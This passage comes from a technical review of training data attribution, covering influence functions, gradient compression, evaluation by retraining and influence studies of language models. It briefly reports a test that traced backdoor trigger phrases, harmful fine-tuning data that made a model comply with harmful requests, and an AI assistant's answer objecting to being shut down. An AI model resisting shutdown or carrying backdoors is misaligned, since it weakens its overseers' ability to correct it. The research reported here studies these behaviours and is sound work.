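| Gauss–Newton instead of the Hessian | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| Ignoring links between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC within each layer | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The approximation with the largest error did not always lower LDS the most. After 10 epochs, switching to the Gauss–Newton matrix caused only 4% of the error but most of the fall in LDS, because the network still fitted its data badly. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring the links between layers lowered LDS the most, but the total fall was smaller because the methods' scores were much closer together.

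In deeper networks, EK-FAC's directions drifted further from those of the true curvature, and correcting the curvature along these directions cannot fix the directions themselves. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) derives an upper limit on EK-FAC's error that depends only on how well it estimates the curvature along each direction. The derivation assumes the directions are correct, so the limit may be too low for deep networks.

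Hong's team used no damping in these experiments and instead discarded every direction with a curvature below 0.0001. The harm from each approximation could be quite different in ordinary use, because damping makes small curvatures matter less and because the networks tested were tiny.

ASTRA, a method from Andrew Wang and colleagues, starts from EK-FAC's approximation of the inverse and improves it with repeated corrections like those of LiSSA. According to Hong and colleagues, this raises accuracy and needs fewer steps than starting from nothing. It still takes hundreds of steps per query, which EK-FAC by itself avoids.

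### The cost of the training gradients

Once EK-FAC has made the inverse fast to compute, most of the remaining work is computing a gradient for every training example. Each gradient takes as much compute as it does in training, and language models usually train for only one or a few epochs, so scoring the whole training set once can take about as much compute as training the model did. Grosse and colleagues estimated that each search would cost millions of dollars for the models of 2023.

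One of two attempts to reduce this computation searched only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This misses any passage that influenced the model through its meaning rather than its wording.

The other technique was query batching. The gradient of a training example does not depend on the query, so a program can compute it once, compare it with hundreds of queries, and discard it. To do this, the program has to keep the product of the inverse curvature and each query's gradient in memory. For each query, this product has as many entries in each layer as the layer has weights.

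Grosse's team found that it could compress each table to rank 32 by writing it as a sum of 32 tables, each the product of one column and one row. For a layer that links 768 units to 3,072, this takes 122,880 numbers instead of 2.4 million. The compression hardly changed the scores. With batching, the team scanned at least 10 million passages for most of its experiments, which was still only a fraction of the training data.

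### Compressing gradients or leaving out the curvature

Query batching recomputes the training gradients for each new batch of queries. Other methods compute them once and store them in compressed form, usually by random projection, which makes each stored number a random combination of all the entries in the gradient. Multiplying the corresponding stored numbers for two gradients gives, on average, the dot product of the original gradients. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (2, −1) have a dot product of 5. Adding the two entries of each gradient gives 4 and 1, with a product of 4. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives 2 and 3, with a product of 6, so the two products average 5. Real programs keep thousands of such combinations so that the random errors mostly cancel.

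*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the main methods of this kind. One of them, TRAK (2023), projects the gradients of the model's output into a lower-dimensional space and corrects for curvature there. The curvature matrix has only as many rows as each projected gradient has entries, so TRAK can invert it directly. It then averages the scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data.

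The projection matrix itself can become too large. Compressing the 2.4 million gradient entries of the GPT-2 layer to 36,864 numbers would take a random matrix with 87 billion entries. LoGra, from 2024, uses the fact that each gradient is computed from a layer's inputs and its output slopes. It projects the 768 values on one side of the layer to 96 and the 3,072 on the other to 384. This also gives 36,864 numbers, but the two random matrices have only 1.3 million entries in total.

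TrackStar refines TRAK for language models. It rescales the gradients using statistics that the optimiser collects during training, and adapts the curvature correction to the task of the query. It has been applied to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 160 billion tokens of its training text. The stored gradients can take up to 87 terabytes.

The simplest methods leave out the curvature. Gradient similarity is the dot product of the two examples' gradients in the finished model, or the cosine of the angle between them. TracIn, from 2020, adds up these dot products over several versions of the model saved during training. This resembles the credit that Wang, Mittal and colleagues assign at each training step, and it can detect an example that mattered early in training. Many people use only the final version, which reduces TracIn to gradient similarity.

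Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, measured the trade-offs between these choices. They scored 232,585 passages of Wikipedia text they had used to train GPT-2 small, and calculated the LDS from 100 random halves of the data. Their own method, LoRIF, stores each of LoGra's compressed tables as the product of a few columns and a few rows, and keeps only the strongest directions of curvature. The times below cover scoring all the passages against one batch of queries, but not the preparation.

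| Method | Storage | Time | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 575 GiB | 210 seconds | 0.06 |
| LoGra | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, smallest error | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |
| EK-FAC | 2 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |

Gradient similarity scored 0.06 and LoGra scored 0.31. Both used gradients compressed to the same size, so nearly all of the difference comes from LoGra's use of curvature, which added one second. EK-FAC scored highest but took hundreds of times as long as LoGra because it had to recompute every training gradient. LoGra spent about 96% of its time reading stored gradients from disk, so LoRIF, which stores smaller files, is also faster.

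Li's team applied LoRIF to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Retraining such a model hundreds of times was infeasible, so they took the highest-scoring examples for each query, trained on them for one more step, and measured how much the probability of the query's text rose. LoRIF's examples raised it by 0.39%, compared with 0.18% for LoGra's, and LoRIF used less storage. This tests whether the examples help the finished model, which is close to what the PBRF describes, but it provides little evidence about their part in the original training.

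Computing scores from only some of the layers also saves work. Researchers have often used just the last layer, while Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues (2022) recommended the first, the word embeddings. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested these choices on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added errors to the training data, removed the 30% of examples with the worst scores, and retrained. Scores from the middle attention layers worked better than scores from the embeddings. Ranking the examples separately in each layer and combining the ranks often worked better than averaging the scores, because one layer with large gradients could no longer outweigh the rest. Grosse and colleagues left out the attention layers, so their scores may have missed useful information.

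### Sampling instead of inverting

Kreer and colleagues avoid the inverse altogether. Their Bayesian influence function considers a whole cloud of parameter settings around the trained network. Settings with a low training loss are more likely, and so are those close to the trained parameters. If the loss on a training example and the loss on the query tend to rise and fall together across this cloud, the example supports the model's behaviour on the query. The score is the covariance of the two losses:

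score = Cov(L(z, θ), L(q, θ))

The paper defines influence with a minus sign because it describes the effect of adding weight to a training example rather than removing the example. The formula follows from a standard result in statistical physics. Giving an example more weight makes parameter settings with a high loss on that example less likely, and the average query loss changes at a rate equal to minus the covariance between the example's loss and the query loss.

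For the model that predicts the mean of 2, 4, 4, 6 and 14, the distribution over the weight is normal, with mean 6 and variance 0.1. The Bayesian score, which is the covariance between the loss on the example 14 and the loss on a query of 10, is 12.82. The classical prediction is 12.8, and the difference comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the classical formula leaves out. Both are well below 20, the true change in the query's loss when 14 is removed, because both are rates of change at the current weight.

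The covariance exists even if the Hessian has no inverse. The pull towards the trained parameters acts as damping, and when the cloud is narrow, the score reduces to the damped influence function. The method also works for every type of layer, while EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional ones.

To estimate the covariance, a program takes small training steps with random noise added, while pulling the parameters back towards their trained values. After each step, it records the losses on the training examples and queries. This method doesn't require gradients for individual examples. The recorded losses also give a score for every pair of tokens with little extra computation. In one example, the loss on "She" varied with the loss on its French translation, "elle".

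On an image network with about 2 million parameters, the Bayesian scores predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC did. They were slightly better for small datasets and slightly worse for large ones, but took about five times as long to compute. For the largest language models in the paper, they were about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC in a test with 400 passages and 18 queries. EK-FAC would compare better with many more queries, because its lengthy preparation happens only once.

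That speed test did not measure accuracy, since retraining the models would have taken too much compute. In the one language model that the team did retrain, which had 14 million parameters, EK-FAC predicted the results better. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling. The random steps may not cover the cloud properly, and nobody yet knows how to choose its width for a language model. The width is also part of the definition of the score, so researchers who choose different widths measure slightly different things.

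*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) addresses the randomness of training. Two runs on identical data give different networks, so removing an example changes the distribution of networks that training could produce. Any comparison between influence scores and retraining has to separate that change from the variation between runs.

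## How well influence scores predict the effect of retraining

A developer who wants to delete or buy data needs scores that predict how retraining will change the model. Researchers test influence scores by changing the training set, retraining, and comparing the results with the predictions. Agreement ranges from near-perfect to none, partly because retraining is a noisy measurement.

### Three tests

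The most direct test is to remove one training example, retrain the model, and compare the change in the query loss with the predicted change. Researchers usually repeat this for a few dozen examples and report the correlation, as Koh and Liang did with handwritten digits.

Researchers can also remove the highest-scoring examples for a query all at once. If the scores are right, the model should then do worse on the query than it would if the same number of random examples were removed. The effect is larger and easier to detect, but a few of the removed examples could cause all of it.

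The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the scores of all the examples together. It builds on datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. Researchers make a datamodel by retraining on many random subsets of the data, then fitting a linear formula that predicts the output on a query from which examples are in the subset. Each example's weight in the formula is its score. Fitting a datamodel takes a great many training runs. The LDS uses fewer random subsets to test scores from a method that needs less computation.

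Suppose an influence function gives training examples a, b, c and d scores of 5, 3, 1 and −2 for a query. Researchers retrain a model on each of five pairs of these examples and record the probability that each retrained model assigns to the right answer.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured probability | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 8 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 |
| a, c | 6 | 2 | 0.84 | 1 |
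| b, c | 4 | 3 | 0.66 | 4 |
| a, d | 3 | 4 | 0.70 | 3 |
| c, d | −1 | 5 | 0.42 | 5 |

Four of the ranks are off by 1, so the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation for m subsets is 1 − 6S/(m(m² − 1)), where S is this sum. With m = 5, that gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Researchers repeat the calculation for many queries and average the results.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures only how well the predictions rank the training subsets, so predictions that are all ten times too small can still have an LDS of 1. Training noise limits the score. If the noise in a single run is as large as the true spread between subsets, even perfect predictions reach a correlation of only about 0.7. Averaging ten runs per subset raises this maximum to about 0.95. The LDS of 0.39 that EK-FAC reached on GPT-2 small is therefore hard to judge without knowing how noisy the retrained models were.

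### Why removing one example fails at scale

Training runs on identical data differ because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Suppose that removing an example raises the query loss by 0.0001, and that the losses of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.01. If researchers average m runs with the example and m runs without it, the standard error of the difference is 0.01 × √(2/m). The effect is twice the standard error when

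0.0001 = 2 × 0.01 × √(2/m), so m = 80,000

Researchers would need 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it to detect the effect. With one run of each kind, the noise in the difference is about 140 times as large as the effect.

Diminishing returns make the effect of a single example harder to measure by retraining as datasets grow. Covert and colleagues found that ten times as much data reduces a typical example's contribution by a factor of 10 to 32. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it rises by a factor of 100 to about 1,000 if the noise stays the same.

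Larger changes are much easier to measure. If 100 examples each have an effect of 0.0001 on the loss and the effects add up, removing all of them changes the loss by 0.01, and 8 runs of each kind are enough to detect the change. A single rare example can also have a visible effect on the few queries it supports, as with the memorised images that Feldman and Zhang found.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence scores on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. They trained ResNet-50, a deep image network, and picked two test images at random. They then left out high-scoring training images one at a time and continued training for two epochs. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was below 0.15 for both test images.

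As a check, they trained for two more epochs without removing any images. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066, although overall accuracy barely changed. Changes of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million, so the low correlations are weak evidence against influence functions.

*f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all give inconsistent scores when the training data is reshuffled. A developer who trains the same model twice could therefore get two different lists of influential examples.

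### Treating the trained model as random

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, measure an example's influence by how removing it changes the distribution of models that training could produce. Removing an example can change the average output or how much the output varies between runs. The LDS measures how well a method predicts changes in the average.

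In one curve-fitting experiment, removing one training point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A score based on the average would have missed most of that point's importance. In an experiment on handwritten digits, influence functions identified training images whose removal would make a prediction more consistent between runs, and retraining confirmed the effect.

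Mlodozeniec's team conclude that leave-one-out tests are noisy but not invalid. A method can predict the change in the distribution of results across retraining runs well and still correlate poorly with individual runs. This is a good defence of the scores as predictions about a training method, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know how a document affected one particular model.

### Evidence against influence functions in deep networks

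Some of the failures that Basu and colleagues found were not due to randomness in retraining. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, they removed the usual sources of randomness by using the whole training set at every step and starting each retraining run from the trained parameters. The network was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay but 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The influence function's straight-line approximation was less accurate in deeper networks, where the loss was more sharply curved.

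For larger image networks, the team took the 40 training images with the most influence on a test image and compared the predictions with the results of retraining. The table gives rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay. The "hard" test image had the highest loss and the "typical" one had the median loss.

| Network | Digits, hard | Digits, typical | CIFAR-10, hard | CIFAR-10, typical |
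|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The predictions were mostly worse for the deeper networks, but each correlation used only 40 images, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 could be due to chance. Weight decay did not help consistently. For the hard test image, training without it lowered the rank correlation for every network on digits but raised it for three of the five on CIFAR-10. In the small convolutional network, the predictions were good for the highest-scoring training images and much worse for low-scoring ones.

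Bae and colleagues argue in reply that retraining is the wrong target because influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). This explains much of the disagreement. In their tests on five networks, the rank correlations between influence functions and retraining from scratch ranged from −0.08 to 0.12. But each correlation came from only 20 removals, with one retraining run per removal, so the near-zero values could reflect noise as well as a wrong target.

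Noise cannot explain the Iris results. Damping might explain some of them, since Basu's team had to add it when they trained without weight decay. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) describes the reason for the fragility as unclear and examines the metrics and procedures for validating influence functions.

### Poor results on language models

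Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They tested two approximate influence functions, LiSSA and DataInf, along with gradient similarity, which ignores curvature. For comparison, they used representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts and needs no gradients.

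The table shows how often the top-ranked training example for Llama 2 was of the expected kind. For a harmful answer, this meant a harmful example. In the backdoor test, it meant an example containing the same trigger phrase as the query.

| Task | Three gradient-based methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 92.5–95% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
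| Five kinds of emotion | 27–33% | 88.5% |
| Ten kinds of grammar exercise | 14–39% | 100% |
| Ten kinds of arithmetic problem | 98–99% | 100% |
| Five backdoor triggers | 26–43% | 100% |

When 8% of the examples were harmful, choosing at random would have succeeded 8% of the time. DataInf succeeded 7.3% of the time, and LiSSA and gradient similarity almost never did.

Most of these tasks do not measure the effect of retraining. A sentence labelled "sad" may be most influenced by one labelled "angry" that helps the model learn the difference. The harmful-data task is better supported because Li's team also trained models with and without the harmful examples. Llama 2 complied with about 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the mixed data, compared with 0.5% after fine-tuning on harmless data alone. The harmful examples therefore caused the behaviour as a group, but the scores did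 not identify them.

The team also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected. For emotions and grammar, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models than those chosen by the gradient-based methods. For arithmetic, all the methods did about equally well.

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. One is that damping overwhelms the curvature in large models, because the loss is almost flat in most directions, so they argue that an influence function becomes little more than gradient similarity. LiSSA did perform almost exactly like gradient similarity in their tests, though they did not test EK-FAC. The argument is weaker for curved directions. With damping of 0.1, the inverse multiplies the part of a gradient in a flat direction by 10, but the part in a direction with a curvature of 10 by only about 0.1. The gradients of training examples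 tend to lie in the curved directions, because curvature in the Gauss–Newton matrix reflects how strongly the model's outputs respond to a change in that direction. In the LoRIF experiments on GPT-2, methods that used curvature had a far higher LDS than gradient similarity.

Another proposed reason is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The accuracy of the influence scores varied across saved versions of the model, while representation similarity remained accurate.

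They also argue that changes in parameters are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful data and on harmless data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the resulting models behaved completely differently. This is a good argument against using distance to measure influence. But an influence score also depends on the direction of the change, because it multiplies the change by the gradient of the query, so two changes of the same size can have very different scores.

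### Following the training run

Influence functions use the model at the end of training. Another approach, called unrolled differentiation, follows an example's effect through every later training step. The difference matters most when a model sees each example only once, as is common in language-model training.

The one-parameter model that predicts θ starts at θ = 0 and is trained on 4, then 6, then 11. With squared loss and a learning rate of 0.25, each step moves θ halfway to the new value, so θ goes to 2, then 4, then 7.5. Each step also halves any earlier difference in θ. Training on 4 added 2 to θ, and the two later steps reduced that difference to 0.5. Skipping the step for 4 should therefore lower the final θ by 0.5.

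| Example skipped | Actual change in θ | Unrolled differentiation | Influence function at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.17 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 11 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −1.17 |

The influence function gives the wrong sign for two examples, 4 and 6. At the end of training, θ is 7.5, so both seem to pull it down, although they raised it when the model trained on them. Unrolled differentiation is exact here because the curvature is constant, but it is an approximation in a neural network.

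The unrolled estimate and the influence function can agree after long training. Mlodozeniec's team prove that, under certain conditions, the unrolled estimate converges to the influence function, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. The conditions include a learning rate that shrinks suitably and convergence to a local minimum. In a test on a small regression dataset, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 0.9 late in training.

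According to *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, unrolled differentiation usually predicts the effect of retraining better than influence functions do, but it takes more computation because it has to account for the curvature at every step. SOURCE, a 2024 method from Juhan Bae and colleagues, reduces the computation by dividing the training run into segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each. It needs only a few saved versions of the model. MAGIC, a 2025 method from Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, calculates the derivative through the whole run and fixes the random choices made during training. Ilyas and Engstrom describe it as near-optimal, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many queries because it has to work back through the run for each one.

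In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured where the errors in trajectory-based methods come from. They skipped an example in one training step, repeated the rest of the run with the same batches, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted change. Keeping the random choices the same removes nearly all the training noise.

The largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Deng's team derived a version that follows AdamW. The table shows the rank correlations between influence scores and the measured effects of retraining.

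| Model and data | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 10^−3 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small network, digits | 10^−5 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10^−4 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10^−5 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 6 × 10^−6 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 5 × 10^−7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

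Most of the remaining error came from approximating each training step with a straight line. This error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over later steps, so the estimates were nearly perfect for examples used close to the end of training and worse for earlier ones. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. In tests on digits, its estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error, so the formula could help a developer decide which scores to trust.

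A correlation of 0.84 in this test measures how well the method predicts a repeat of the same run with one example missing from one step, so it is not comparable with an LDS of 0.84. Retraining with a new random order reintroduces training noise.

### Why scores do not add up for groups

Developers usually delete or add many examples at once, and the simplest way to predict the effect is to add up the individual scores. This fails when the value of one example depends on another. In the earlier case of two identical examples, removing either copy alone causes no loss, but removing both causes a loss of 0.6. The two leave-one-out effects add up to zero, so the predicted loss from removing both is also zero.

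Complementary examples cause the opposite error. Suppose one web page says that a bakery is next to the library, and another gives the library's street. A model needs both pages to name the bakery's street, and this ability adds 0.6 to the model's value. Removing either page lowers that value by 0.6, so the sum predicts a drop of 1.2 from removing both, but the actual drop is 0.6.

Removing a large group of training examples changes the curvature of the loss, which influence functions treat as fixed. Suppose a dataset has 50 readings of 14 and 50 of −2, with a mean of 6. The summed influence scores predict that removing all the readings of 14 will lower the mean by 4, but it falls by 8.

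Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, correct for both problems. They divide the sum by 1 − p, where p is the fraction of the data in the group. In the example with 100 readings, p is 0.5, so the corrected prediction is exactly −8. They also add a term for interactions between the examples in the group, which matters when the group's curvature differs from that of the whole dataset.

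For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the formula predicted the effect of removing a random half of the training data better than summed scores did, raising the correlation with retraining by more than 55%. It also helped with groups of images of the same digit, even small groups, because similar examples push the model in the same direction. In a neural network with two hidden layers, however, both the formula and summed scores underestimated the effects of removal, and neither correlated significantly with retraining.

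An earlier study by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues in 2019 was more favourable to simply adding up influence scores. Basu, Pope and Feizi cite it as evidence that influence functions can be accurate for large groups when the loss is convex (never curves downward). The two findings are easier to reconcile if accuracy means correlation between predicted and actual effects. If every prediction is half the true effect, the correlation is still perfect, but a developer who relied on the predictions would expect only half the actual damage.

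Adding up influence scores is most likely to fail when the highest-scoring examples for a query are removed together, because those examples are often alike. The LDS is measured on random halves of the data, which usually keep some examples of each common kind. A method with a high LDS may therefore still be wrong about what happens when a developer deletes every document on one subject.

### How far attribution methods agree

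Comparing methods with each other takes much less compute than retraining. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters, scoring 1,000 random documents for each model. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words.

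One measure of agreement was how often one method's scores correctly predicted which of two documents another method ranked higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was generally above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. Even then there were exceptions, such as a pair of gradient-based methods that agreed on only 56% of comparisons for general instruction data. When the methods used different kinds of information, accuracy exceeded 65% only for some pairs of word-overlap and embedding methods. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible.

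Gradient similarity and the influence function also had a negligible rank correlation, although each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents while disagreeing on the full ranking. Another possible explanation is that their test fits a separate, possibly negative, weight for each query, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would predict each other perfectly. If the rankings matched for some queries and were reversed for others, the average correlation would be close to zero but the predictions would still be accurate.

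The study shows that the choice of method can determine which documents appear influential, but it does not show which methods are right, because it did not retrain any models to check the scores. It also shows the risk of using a method that takes little compute to choose candidates for one that takes a lot, as Grosse and colleagues did when they searched only passages that shared distinctive words with the query. If the two methods rank documents differently, the first may discard the examples that the second would have ranked highest.

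## What influence studies find in language models

Influence scores may not accurately predict the effects of retraining, but researchers also use them to study how language models learn. The passages that score highest for an answer can suggest whether a model copied it, combined many sources or learned a general method. The scores don't have to be exact for this purpose, but the highest-scoring passages have to be informative. This is hard to judge because a reader can nearly always find some connection between the passages and the query.

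### Copying or combining

In 2023 Grosse and colleagues published the first influence study of large language models. They used EK-FAC to score the influence of 512-token passages on four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Many of the queries were answers from an AI assistant that ran on a larger model than these four. The scores therefore show which pre-training text makes such an answer more likely in the smaller models, but they don't explain why the assistant gave it.

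A score in this study estimates how much the natural logarithm of the answer's probability would rise if the training data contained one more copy of the passage. A score of 1 corresponds to multiplying the probability by e (about 2.7), and a score of 0.1 to raising it by about 11%. In the team's plots for eight queries to the largest model, no passage scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a log probability of −13.9, so one more copy of a passage with a score of 0.1 would move it less than 1% of the way to 0, the log probability of a certain answer.

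Influence was very unevenly distributed. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues suspect that the figures understate the concentration, because the figures leave out negative scores that might cancel many of the small positive ones. But 1% of several million passages is tens of thousands, so the model's answers seem to draw on a great deal of text.

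This is evidence against the idea that models mostly repeat memorised passages. The team also examined many of the assistant's answers using a keyword search, which favours near-copies. Apart from famous quotations, they found no clear case of a copied sentence or line of argument. To check that the method could detect copying, they tested it on six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*. The top 100 results all contained nearly identical text.

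Low scores alone do not rule out memorisation, however. The top passage for the *Anna Karenina* sentence contained it word for word but scored only 0.009, probably because the model had seen the sentence so often that another copy would hardly change its prediction. The absence of near-copies from the lists is better evidence against memorisation, but the team searched only a fraction of the training data and could have missed a passage that occurred once. Feldman and Zhang's experiments with images show that networks do memorise some rare examples.

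The largest model's top passages were often related to the query in meaning, while the smallest model's top passages often just shared words with it. The table gives some of the team's examples, with scores in brackets.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant refuses to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | Remarks on parody that share the phrase "a race to the bottom" (0.681) | An article on designing safe goals for a cleaning robot (0.126) |
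| A sum about clips sold to friends | A legal dispute over clips on a lift (0.411) | A calculation of average numbers of friends (0.081) |
| A joke account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions (2.570) | A satire on Brexit (0.096) |
| Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index | An economics text that names the index (0.122) | Another economics text that names the index (0.055) |

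*Under the Influence* summarises the 2023 study as finding that surface features, rather than meaning, drive the scores. This fairly describes the smallest model in most of these examples, but not the largest.

The examples are illustrative, and the team did not always show the highest-scoring passage. They usually left out passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They do not know whether the influence of such passages is real or an error in the method. As a broader check, they paid readers to summarise the top passages for seven queries, including the ones they had marked as suspect, and the readers found most of them relevant.

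Lists of the most influential passages can also miss abilities that a model learns from a very large number of passages. When the assistant objected to being shut down, the most influential passages for the largest model were mainly science fiction about lifelike machines. Grosse and colleagues take this as support for the view that the model was imitating its training text rather than planning, but they call the evidence against planning weak. If a model had learned to plan from many passages that each contributed a little, no single passage would stand out.

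### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether models solve simple mathematics by retrieving answers they have seen. They scored 5 million passages, about 2.5 billion tokens, for two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions required doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line between two points or solving a linear equation, and the models wrote out their steps.

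The team searched the 500 top-ranked passages for each question to see whether they contained the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model, and for 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For mathematics, they found answers only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Yet for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search of the sample found passages that contained the answer to one of the steps but ranked outside the top 500.

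Many of the highly ranked passages showed how to solve that kind of problem. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 passages for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A passage that scored highly for one slope question also tended to score highly for slope questions with other numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, and neither did most control questions that looked like mathematics but required no reasoning. However, similar formatting explained part of the correlation between the questions that did require reasoning.

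Code was heavily over-represented both among the passages that most supported the model's answers in mathematics and among those that worked most strongly against them. Material from the question-and-answer site StackExchange was ten times as common in the first group as in the training data, and similarly common in the second. These results therefore don't show that adding just any code would help with mathematics.

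Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many texts rather than looking up answers. They think it unlikely that the models instead rely on rare passages that the random sample missed, because the top passages were clearly relevant and subtraction of small numbers is common in ordinary text.

Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that the scores reflect which procedures the model has yet to master rather than how it first learned them. If a model already predicts "7 − 4 = 3" with near certainty, its gradient on that text is almost zero. A passage containing the equation would then score low even if the model had first learned subtraction from passages like it.

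The team tested the scores by retraining only at the fine-tuning stage. Removing the highest-scoring examples from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data lowered its accuracy on reasoning and reading tasks more than removing random examples did. Retraining the models from the start would have been far too expensive, so nobody has confirmed that the slope formulas cause the slope answers.

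### Stating a fact and changing an answer

A passage can state a fact without making a model more likely to give that fact as an answer. Grosse and colleagues showed this with invented facts, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". When the query gave the office and asked for the name, reworded versions of the sentence kept a high influence score as long as the name came last, but the score fell sharply when the name came first. Deleting the words about the presidency did not change the remaining score, so that score came from the name alone.

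Order also mattered in translation. For a query that translated English into Chinese, a training passage with each English sentence before its Chinese version had an influence score of 0.116. Putting the Chinese first reduced the score to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Chinese text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a transformer represents the words it has read in its lower layers and forms its predictions in the upper ones. Training on "Pfaff was the first president" would then change how the model reads the name, but not how it produces it. They caution that a full training run might connect reading the name with producing it in ways that influence functions cannot capture.

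Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far the passages that state a fact differ from the passages that change a model's answer, using 5,415 facts. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages from the web and searched all of them with TrackStar. They compared the results with those from a standard keyword search (BM25) and a search based on text embeddings, neither of which uses the model.

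The team judged the top ten passages for each fact in two ways. They had a separate language model check whether any passage stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Facts stated in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | +0.83% |
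| Text embeddings | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without its main curvature correction | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| The same, without scaling gradients to equal length | 1.5% | +0.04% |

Keyword search was much better at finding text that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times as much effect on the model's answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the ones already labelled as stating the fact raised the probability of the answer by 0.52%, while TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%. The gap is therefore not just due to keyword search picking poor statements of the facts.

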